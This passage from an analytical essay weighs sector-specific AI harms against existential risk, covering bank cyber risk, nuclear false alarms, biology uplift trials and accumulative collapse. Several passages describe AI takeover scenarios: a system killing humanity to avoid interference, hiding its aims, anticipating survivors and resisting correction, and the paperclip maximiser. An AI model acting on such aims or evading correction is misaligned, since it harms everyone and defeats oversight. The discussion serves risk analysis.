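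Actual attacks have been much less alarming. In November 2026 the ECB found that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Most of those attacks had little impact, according to CNA.

The ECB's finding and the official warnings can both be right. The ECB counted what happened while the most capable models were new or not yet available, whereas Bailey and the ESRB were warning about rare attacks that would be much larger than any in that record. Twenty-one months without a disaster is good evidence that such attacks do not happen every month, but the period is too short to show whether the yearly chance is 1% or 10%. The warnings give no probability. AI also helps defenders, and Bailey wrote that it offered significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders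 will gain more.

An attack can stop a bank from working without entering its systems. In a November 2025 speech, a supervisor at the ECB (2025) noted that banks could suffer from disruption to power grids or to the companies that provide their computing. Accidental faults can also spread across sectors through shared suppliers. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes how a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security firm whose customers included airlines and hospitals, disrupted services in many countries in July 2024.

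A common cause makes sectors more likely to fail together, as it does with banks. Suppose electricity and payments each have a 1% chance of a long failure in any year. If the failures are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose half of each sector's risk comes from a single attack that would disable both. Each sector still has about a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail in the same year rises to about one in 200, which is fifty times as high. The attack would also make them fail on the same day instead of months apart.

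Each sector's emergency plans may assume that the other is working. A bank has generators, but they need fuel, and a fuel company that cannot receive payments may stop delivering. A hospital can accept invoices instead of card payments for a few weeks if its suppliers can still borrow from their banks. The ECB's advice for AI-powered attacks included asking customers to keep enough cash at home. This would help a family buy food while card payments were down, but only if the shops could open.

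A shared attack could also start a financial crisis. Dayanc quotes Bailey's concern that a large shock, or several together, might set off many weaknesses in the financial system at once. In July, the Bank of England thought this had become more likely since December, partly because hedge funds had borrowed much more to buy shares. It still judged British banks, households and companies resilient overall. The official warnings are about systemic financial risk, which is far less severe than human extinction.

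### When a crisis adds to existential risk

A financial crisis would be an existential risk factor if it made war between great powers more likely and some of those wars destroyed humanity's prospects. A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

added existential risk = increase in the yearly chance of war × number of years × share of such wars that are existential

No one has measured these inputs, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a severe crisis raises the yearly chance of a great-power war by 0.5 percentage points for eight years, roughly the average time that incomes took to recover in Reinhart and Rogoff's study. Suppose also that one in a hundred such wars would be existential. The crisis then adds

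0.5 percentage points × 8 × 1% = 0.04 percentage points

or one chance in 2,500. Multiplying by eight slightly overstates the risk because only the first war counts. If the yearly chance was 1% before the crisis, the exact answer is about 0.037 points. This correction is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

| Increase in yearly chance of war | Years | Share of wars that are existential | Added existential risk |
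|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5 | 0.1% | 0.0005 points (1 in 200,000) |
| 0.5 points | 2 | 1% | 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) |
| 0.5 points | 8 | 1% | 0.04 points (1 in 2,500) |
| 0.5 points | 8 | 10% | 0.4 points (1 in 250) |
| 1 point | 10 | 10% | 1 point (1 in 100) |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, and a reasonable person could defend inputs near either end. The increase could also be negative, because a government that has just spent heavily to rescue its banks may have less money for its army, and governments that need one another's help in a crisis may become more cautious about fighting.

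These figures also apply only if the crisis happens. Estimating how much a faulty AI model adds to existential risk through this route requires multiplying again by the chance that it causes a crisis on that scale. If AI raised the chance of a severe crisis by one percentage point over the next decade, the added existential risk would be 1% of one in 2,500, or one in 250,000.

A one in 250,000 chance of an existential war is small, but if such a war killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 32,000 deaths. A dam or an aircraft design with that expected toll would get a great deal of attention. However, the one in 250,000 estimate depends on a series of guesses, and any one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

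In the main example, the crisis raises the chance of a great-power war by about four percentage points over the eight years. If a survivable war killed 100 million people, the added risk of such wars would mean about 4 million expected deaths, compared with about 3.2 million from existential wars. People who count only those now alive therefore have as much reason to worry about survivable wars as about existential ones. Existential wars account for most of the expected loss only for someone who, like Parfit, also counts the future that would be lost.

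Very different sorts of harm can be risk factors. A failed harvest or an insult between two presidents could also make a war slightly more likely, but nobody would put either in the same category as human extinction. The important questions are how large the effect is and whether anything else could interrupt it. A financial crisis could also contribute to a slower decline, in which many small harms weaken institutions over decades, but that needs a different calculation.

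### What must still fail before extinction

Most disasters stop long before they threaten humanity. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain why by dividing the path to extinction into three stages. At the origin, something starts a catastrophe that people failed to prevent. During scaling, it grows into a global catastrophe because people could not contain it. In the endgame, it kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to last in the long run. The three defences are prevention, response and resilience, and the probability of extinction from a particular danger is

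p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then ends humanity.

A worldwide banking collapse with no war could get through the first two stages, since prevention would have failed and central banks might be unable to contain the damage. But it would almost certainly stop at the third, because land, factories and skills survive a banking collapse. Some people would die of poverty and lack of medical care, possibly a great many, but the rest could trade with cash, barter or a new currency while they rebuilt the banks. So e would be close to zero, and p would be too, however likely the collapse was.

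The collapse is more dangerous if it helps to start another disaster that can pass through all three stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a war between smaller allies of the great powers that escalates into a nuclear war and permanently ends civilisation. Prevention can fail because each side prefers fighting to the settlement on offer, even though peace would leave both better off. A financial crisis could contribute to such a war by bringing aggressive leaders to power or by breaking up cooperation between governments.

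The war then has to spread. Nuclear weapons make this easier because they concentrate so much power in a few hands that damage can grow enormously in one or two steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this leverage. An epidemic usually grows through many smaller steps, and each one gives people another chance to respond. Leverage may leave only one or two chances, but blocking a single step can prevent almost all of the damage, so a reliable telephone line between two presidents could be extremely valuable.

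Even a nuclear war that destroyed the largest cities would have to overcome humanity's resilience to cause extinction. Much of humanity lives far from any likely target, and some people have years of stored food. But smoke in the atmosphere could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class as damage to habitat. Survivors might also never recover the ability to run an advanced society, and then die from a later danger that such a society could easily have stopped. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the likelihood of that permanent loss an open and important question.

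The figures in the main example fit this scheme. Let the crisis add 4 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war, let 20% of such wars become global catastrophes, and let 5% of those end humanity's prospects. Then

p = 4% × 20% × 5% = 0.04%

which is the same 0.04 percentage points as before. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result. Better bank regulation would make the crisis less likely, and with it only those wars that begin with a crisis. Food reserves and secure communication between nuclear powers would help however the war began. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that a government with a large enough budget spend money on all three defences, since the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out.

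So far the example has assumed that the crisis only makes war more likely. It could also weaken the later defences, because a government in debt may cut its food reserves and voters who distrust foreigners may elect leaders who refuse to cooperate. Suppose the chance of a great-power war over those eight years was 8% without the crisis. The existential risk from war would then be 8% × 20% × 5%, or 0.08%. If the crisis raises the chance of war to 12% and makes each later failure a tenth more likely, the risk becomes 12% × 22% × 5.5%, or about 0.145%. The crisis then adds about 0.065 percentage points, compared with 0.04 if it only made war more likely, partly because it makes wars that would have happened anyway more dangerous.

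Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard this kind of weakening as the main feature of a risk factor. A regional war that never spreads can still make it harder for countries to agree on preventing a pandemic. A global catastrophe can do the same on a larger scale, so two disasters in quick succession might end humanity even if neither would alone. A cyberattack that disabled payments and communications could seriously weaken the response to a pandemic, when governments would need both to deliver food and medicine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping plans for a power cut on computers, since an emergency can disable the response to it.

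They also apply the three stages to an AI system that unexpectedly improves rapidly, then kills humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives. Both this scenario and the nuclear war can grow through leverage, but they differ in the endgame. An AI agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate where people would hide and adapt to their plans, which a nuclear war or a banking collapse can't do. This would undermine the resilience that stops most other disasters.

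Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe, and the formula leaves out others, such as a permanent world dictatorship. The political studies are more relevant to that danger because they show that bank failures can help extremists win votes and that, in one country, they helped a party that abolished elections. The Nazi regime fell after twelve years because countries it didn't control defeated it. A world dictatorship would have no foreign armies to defeat it, but extremists who came to power in one country through a financial crisis would still be very far from ruling the world.

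## Sectors where a single failure can be catastrophic

In a few sectors, a single failure could threaten humanity directly, because people there already handle weapons or organisms that can kill on a huge scale. A banking collapse, by contrast, would leave factories intact, so it could threaten humanity only by helping to cause some other disaster.

Four questions help to compare sectors: how much physical harm an error or misuse can cause, how quickly it can do so, whether the harm spreads by itself (each case leads to more without anyone deciding that it should), and who can stop it.

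| Sector | Physical harm it can release | Speed | Spreads by itself | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Almost none directly | Weeks to years | No | Employers, courts |
| Finance | Almost none directly | Seconds to years | Partly, when failing banks weaken others | Exchanges, central banks, governments |
| Medicine | Deaths among the patients treated | Minutes to years | Rarely | Doctors, hospitals, regulators |
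| Nuclear command | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Minutes | No, but each side may retaliate | A few officers and leaders, before launch |
| Biology | Deaths on any scale, if a disease is contagious | Weeks to months | Yes, if contagious | Health authorities, vaccine makers, the public |
| AI development | None directly, but its products enter every other sector | Days to months | No, but companies copy the models | Developers and their customers |

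Hiring best fits the usual picture of limited harm. A faulty screening model may reject thousands of good applicants, and some will lose careers they would otherwise have had. If every employer in a country used the same model, a few people might never find work. But the model can do nothing worse than reject applicants, and an employer or a court can have it switched off.

Errors in medical AI tools can kill patients. Suppose a system that recommends drug doses makes a fatal error for one patient in 20,000, and hospitals use it for a million patients a month. About 50 people would die each month, and the error could go unnoticed for a while because hospitals already expect many thousands of deaths. After six months, 300 people would be dead. But those deaths don't cause further deaths, and hospitals can go back to their old method the day after they find the error. The toll can't exceed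 the number of patients whose doctors follow the system's advice.

### The false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre of Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Relations between the two countries were unusually bad. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's console now showed a missile on its way from the United States, then four more.

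Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, reconstructed what followed mostly from interviews Petrov gave after the incident became public in the 1990s. By its account, he had eight to 15 minutes to check the warning. Readings from other satellites matched it, and bad weather ruled out a visual check. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov suspicious because he didn't think such a high rating could be justified under those conditions. Radar had not confirmed the launches, and he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected reflected sunlight.

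Others besides Petrov could have prevented a war. His superiors would have reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Historians disagree about whether the warning reached the general staff automatically. The Soviets are also believed to have planned to launch only once an attack was under way, which would have left more time to discover the mistake. Even so, another officer might well have confirmed the attack to leaders who had feared one for years. Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

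### What AI could do to the same decision

AI could affect a decision to launch nuclear weapons even if no state ever lets a machine make it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recounts Johnson's argument that nuclear deterrence depends on careful signals between rivals, and that shorter deadlines and machine reasoning nobody can follow could disrupt those signals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build advanced AI would speed up the automation of warfare, which might lead states to delegate launch decisions to machines.

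Faster analysis could also help. If software compared satellite and radar data in one minute instead of five, an officer in Petrov's position would have four more minutes to think. But the officer could lose those minutes if the government shortened the deadline, which it would have reason to do if it feared a faster rival. Governments may also be tempted to automate further. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them.

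AI could also distort judgment by being right nearly all the time. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the warning system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. About 99% of alarms are then false, so an officer who doubts them will almost always be right. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms to one night in 100,000. Half of all alarms would still be false, but a false alarm would come only about once in 270 years. Nobody on duty would have seen one before, so officers would have far less reason to doubt an alarm than Petrov had.

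Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one of varying accuracy. Their own experiment, which had more reassuring results, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

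The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as untested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help officers trust AI about as much as its reliability warrants. But the cadets were also better at the task, which gave them less reason to take advice. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing.

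Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Unlike Petrov, they were wrong when they overruled the machine, so a rule that the human always has the last word doesn't guarantee a good decision.

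Leaders may also ask AI what to do in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight American and Chinese language models on 76 crisis scenarios, asking every question five times with the options in random order. Each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended use in more than 1.9% of its answers. On 57% of the questions, a model's five answers did not all agree. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

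The scenarios had no correct answers, so these percentages don't measure how often the models were wrong. They also don't show what a leader would do with the advice. The inconsistency is more worrying, because an adviser who asks once sees one recommendation with a reason attached and can't tell that asking again might have produced a different recommendation.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. In May 2026 the United States said that it would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role, and China says that human beings must take ultimate responsibility. Britain, France, India and Pakistan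 have made similar commitments, but North Korea and Israel have not. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025 (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*).

The promises are worth having, but the states have not agreed on what they mean, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce them. A promise that a person will decide also does little to restrict which AI-generated warnings and options that person sees. In 1983, for example, Petrov was there to judge the warning, but the danger came from the false alarm on his console.

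### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so people can only stop a mistaken launch before it happens. *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.

Most of the people killed by a large nuclear war would starve. In the larger war modelled, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly. Burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. Three to four years after the war, the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories than before. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people instead, and that each country would distribute its food to keep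 as many people alive as possible. On those assumptions, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which used 2010 figures, have nothing to eat by the end of the second year.

The number of deaths depends heavily on what the survivors do. On the same assumptions, the most destructive version of the India–Pakistan war leaves 2.5 billion people without food. The remaining food production could feed everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none and farmers stopped feeding crops to animals. That is a lot to expect after a nuclear war, but governments could still prevent many of the deaths.

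The amount of soot is in dispute. *Extinction of the human species* cites both the estimate and work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and a milder outcome. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine. It also judged that a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than the full arsenal that some studies had assumed. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads.

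Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgment. That may be so, but the laboratories could still be right. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the question in 2027. The 360 million direct deaths don't depend on the soot, and they alone would be several times the toll of the Second World War.

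Even a catastrophic failure might not cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humanity is so numerous and widely spread. The team considered only extinction, so its conclusion doesn't cover a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

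### Why a contagious disease has no built-in limit

Unlike a warhead, which explodes once, a contagious disease can keep spreading because each infected person can produce more of the pathogen and pass it on. If each case leads to two others, one case becomes about a thousand after ten rounds of infection, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. Starting with a thousand cases instead of one means reaching a billion only ten rounds sooner, so the amount released matters far less than it would with a poison.

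The only fixed limit on an epidemic's size is the number of people who can catch the disease, whereas the loss on a loan is limited to the sum at stake. If each case at first infects two others and nobody changes their behaviour, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease, the same share as in Nagaraj and Lee's chains of failing AI agents. Epidemics often stop well short of that because people stay at home and doctors isolate patients or vaccinate. These defences are more like a trading halt than the limit on a loan, because somebody has to put them in place in time.

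In biology, the concern is that AI might help somebody create or release a dangerous organism, or contribute to an accident with one. Most AI errors in the field carry no such risk. For example, a model that proposes a useless drug wastes a company's money. Vermeer's team found a pandemic a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war, though it would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

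Researchers can test how much AI helps untrained people with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public randomised trial of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

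The main test combined three of the five tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

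The result is reassuring about the average novice in 2025, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial also left out much of what a real project would require, including obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few who succeeded didn't show that they could complete such a project alone.

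Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since, users are becoming more skilled, and a trained biologist can spot wrong answers that would mislead a novice. An average is also a poor guide to a harm that spreads by itself. If a model enabled only one user in 10,000 to succeed, a trial of 153 people would be unlikely to detect the effect, but one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

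### Faults that AI passes on to later AI

AI development matters because other sectors use what it produces, though it causes no physical harm directly. It also matters because developers now use existing models to help build new ones. Existing models write code, produce training examples, and grade or test new models' answers.

Suppose a model that grades answers gives slightly higher scores to those that sound certain. A developer uses its grades to train a new model, which learns to sound certain even when the evidence is weak. Other companies then adapt the new model for their own customers. A bank gets loan assessments that understate doubt, a hospital gets overconfident diagnoses, and a military analyst gets a summary that leaves out the one reading that didn't fit. All three have inherited the same error from the grading model. Petrov's console similarly gave a false alarm the top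 reliability rating.

Testing should catch such faults, but it may miss them if related models run the tests. Suppose a fault passes to each new generation of models unless a test finds it. If an independent test finds it 90% of the time, the chance that it survives three generations is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the model that runs the test shares the fault, and so finds it only 10% of the time, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

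How serious this is depends partly on how much of the work AI does. Published measures come mostly from AI developers, who decide what counts as automated and have reasons to make their products look capable. Even a high figure wouldn't be enough to show that this is serious, because a laboratory could automate most of its programming and still have people check every important result.

A fault in a general-purpose model is easier to remedy than a missile launch or an epidemic, because the developer can withdraw the model and train another, and customers can go back to the previous version. This works only if somebody finds the fault and the system doesn't resist correction. The sector also limits the harm. An overconfident model in a bank can lose only what the bank has at stake, but the same model in an early-warning centre could contribute to a war. The worst harm a fault can cause therefore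 depends on the most dangerous place where people rely on the model without an independent check.

### Where the upper limit comes from

The first premise of the argument for a difference in kind was that harm from AI in a sector has an upper limit. This is trivially true because the number of people is finite, but the premise is useful only if the limit is low, and belonging to one sector doesn't make it low. Nuclear command is a very narrow sector, with a single purpose and its own equipment, yet a failure there could kill more people than every bank failure in history. Finance has a low limit on direct physical harm because it handles money and financial obligations, not because of safeguards such as position limits and deposit insurance.

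A supporter of the premise could reply that "sector-specific" was meant to cover only fields such as lending and hiring. The premise would then be true, but only because failures in those fields can't cause much physical harm, so it might not hold for the next field to adopt AI.

A sector's name can be a poor guide to how bad an AI failure could be. Medicine, for example, includes both appointment-booking software and laboratories that study dangerous viruses. A regulator should instead ask what the AI system can set off and whether anyone could stop it in time.

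The premise therefore fails for catastrophic risk, but it may hold in a weaker form for extinction. Vermeer's team thought none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or industry, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and continue operating after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer doesn't rule out that somebody could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. If the team is right, a malfunction in a dangerous sector could kill billions of people and still leave survivors, and only a system that kept working against them could cause extinction.

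## Whether many small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

Human extinction may require an AI system that keeps working against people, but humanity could also lose its prospects slowly, through ordinary harms. In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis. If she is right, sector-specific risks can't be distinguished from existential risk just because the harm in each sector is limited.

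### Two routes to collapse

A thought experiment that Bostrom made famous illustrates the decisive hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh contrasts with her own. A highly capable AI system has the sole goal of making paperclips. It takes over computers and factories to make more, and it may kill people because they could switch it off. The harm starts with one misaligned system and spreads quickly because that system can reach almost every part of a connected economy. It ends in catastrophe because each gain makes the next one easier and no resistance is strong enough to stop the system.

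According to the accumulative hypothesis, an existential catastrophe begins in many places, with ordinary AI systems that each do limited damage. The damage spreads through particular connections. For example, a flood of fake videos makes people distrust the news, and that distrust then harms elections. Society partly recovers from each disruption but becomes less able to correct itself, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

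The argument depends on four premises: the harms make one another worse, society becomes less resilient, past some threshold it can no longer recover by itself, and the resulting collapse is permanent.

### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, after several kinds of harm have been building up. AI-generated fakes have filled the media, and rational public debate has become nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, so people keep their opinions to themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

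The crisis then unfolds quickly:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets collapse.
3. Protests and riots break out.
4. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
5. AI systems in healthcare and communications make more errors as conditions change around them.
6. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a global response.
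7. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Finance worsens the crisis but doesn't start it. Before the attack, AI trading programs react to one another and unsettle prices, and rival digital currencies undermine the dollar-based system as the world splits into an American and a Chinese bloc. Both help weaken society. After the attack, the market collapse adds to the unrest. Well-capitalized banks would make that collapse less severe, but they couldn't restore the electricity.

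Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging by the end and treats irreversible collapse as a real possibility, but she doesn't identify the step at which recovery becomes impossible. It could plausibly be the sixth, because governments that cannot help one another leave the damaged countries without outside support. But the attack hits three continents, so others may still have power, and engineers can repair a grid even while governments disagree. The wars could do more lasting damage, especially if they were nuclear. In that case the war would cause most of the permanent loss, and the earlier harms would be existential risk factors.

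### When damage builds up

The first premise, that harms interact, is the easiest to accept. A fake video of customers queuing outside a bank does little damage if people believe the central bank's denial, but it could start a bank run if, after years of fakes, they believe nobody. But harms can also weaken one another, since people who have learned to distrust videos are harder to fool with the next fake.

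This is close to Jedlička's main objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), to both Kasirzadeh's account and a second account of gradual decline, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both accounts include feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as protest, regulation and changes in public opinion. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

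The objection is a fair criticism of the 2040 scenario, in which hardly anyone resists until the power goes out, but less so of the underlying theory, which allows for partial recoveries. Resistance can also make things worse. Jedlička expects that it could become violent, and riots are one of the steps by which the 2040 crisis deepens. He also warns against survivorship bias, since people may overestimate how well societies correct themselves if they look only at those that survived.

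Whether resilience declines depends on how fast people repair damage compared with how fast it arrives:

damage next year = damage this year + new damage − repairs

The ESRB feared that AI would uncover weaknesses in banks' software faster than people could fix them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 new weaknesses come to light in a bank's software each year. If the staff can fix 1,500 a year, no backlog ever builds up. If they can fix only 900, the backlog grows by 100 a year and reaches 2,000 after 20 years, even though the number of new weaknesses each year stays the same.

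Now suppose that damage also slows repairs, as in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. The staff could fix 1,500 weaknesses a year if they had no backlog, but they lose time to break-ins and fix one fewer a year for every four weaknesses outstanding. With a backlog of 2,000, they fix 1,000 a year, as many as arrive. A smaller backlog shrinks, while a larger one grows a little faster every year. The threshold is therefore a backlog of 2,000, and the bank can pass it without anything unusual happening that day.

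Suppose the bank has no backlog when a new AI model reveals 1,500 old weaknesses at once, and some years later another model reveals 1,500 more. The outcome depends on how much time passes between the two sets of discoveries.

| Gap between the discoveries | Backlog after the second | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,875 | It grows, and after 7 years the staff have no time for repairs |
| 4 years | 2,279 | It grows, and after 12 years the staff have no time for repairs |
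| 5 years | 1,974 | The staff clear it, but take 20 years |
| 7 years or more | 1,500 | The staff clear it in 7 years |

Either discovery alone would be harmless in the long run. Together they overwhelm the staff only if the second arrives before the staff have repaired enough of the weaknesses from the first. AI could also help with the repairs. If it let the staff fix 300 more weaknesses a year, the threshold would rise to 3,200, and they would clear the backlog even if the discoveries came a year apart.

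Kasirzadeh compares AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Carbon dioxide builds up because natural processes remove it slowly, whereas motorway noise stops when the traffic does. An AI harm could resemble either, since a wrongly refused loan may set an applicant back for a week or for decades.

Banking crises are a rough real-world example. The crises that Funke and colleagues counted average about one every 28 years in each country, and most of the political effects faded within ten. The typical country therefore had time to recover before its next crisis, but if crises arrived at random, about 30% would come within ten years of the previous one. AI could make political damage accumulate by making crises more frequent or recovery slower, though there is no good evidence yet that it does either.

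### Whether society has a threshold

The bank has a threshold because of the rule chosen for its repairs, but it is much harder to say whether a whole society has one. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of any threshold to later research and calls for simulations to test her ideas.

Models of narrower questions show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from 2026, jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly. Firms that can mix people and machines may replace their workers little by little as AI improves. But if every firm already uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can make the machine firms cheaper and drive all the others out of business at once.

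*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models what happens to people's skills when AI does their work. It assumes that people need some existing ability and regular practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. On those assumptions, skills hold up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then collapse. The model might describe one profession, but it is not evidence that civilisation has a similar threshold.

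The same model also gives a reason to doubt that repeated failures always weaken society. When AI fails occasionally, people have to do the work themselves, which keeps them in practice. Harm that people notice can leave them better prepared in other ways too, as when regulators tightened the trading rules after the flash crash of 2010.

The greater danger may be harm that nobody notices. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy can build up through daily use of AI without any single event clearly breaking a rule. For example, a regulator would not investigate a single conversation in which a chatbot agreed slightly too readily. However, the paper presents such harms as a neglected type of risk alongside existential ones, and a harm can accumulate for decades without threatening humanity's future.

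### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or an unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world, so a collapse today could quickly become global.

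This reply shows that trouble can spread faster and further than it used to, but not that the damage would last. The pandemic is an awkward example for her, since trade and travel recovered within a few years.

A better reply is that if every country collapsed together, there would be no outsiders left to help with recovery. When the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, the eastern empire survived for almost another thousand years and preserved books that western scholars later used. Survivors of a global collapse would lack that kind of help, though they could still rebuild for themselves.

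*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate outcomes. Extinction is permanent, but a collapse is permanent only if something prevents the survivors and their descendants from ever rebuilding. For instance, they might lack fuel and metals they could mine with simple tools. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't include such an obstacle.

Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction. She regards the complexity as an advantage, because real societies are complex and the hypothesis gives researchers a reason to look for early warning signs. This is a good reason to collect data, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Without a stated threshold or timescale, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any record. For example, ten calm years could mean that people are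 repairing the damage or that society is weakening unnoticed.

She also mentions a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Her argument supports this version much better. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on the distinction between sudden and accumulating causes to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen.

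### Losing influence without a breakdown

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another slow route, one that doesn't require anything to collapse. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, so they have to offer wages and tolerable conditions. Shops need customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and enough consent for most people to obey the law. Votes and legal rights protect people too, but this dependence gives people bargaining power even where their rights are weak.

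AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete successfully with people in almost every role, including as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions. Companies that kept their human staff would then lose business to companies that used machines instead. As wages disappeared, governments would collect less tax from workers and rely more on taxing AI companies. They would have less reason to listen to citizens, who would then find it harder to get laws that protect them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

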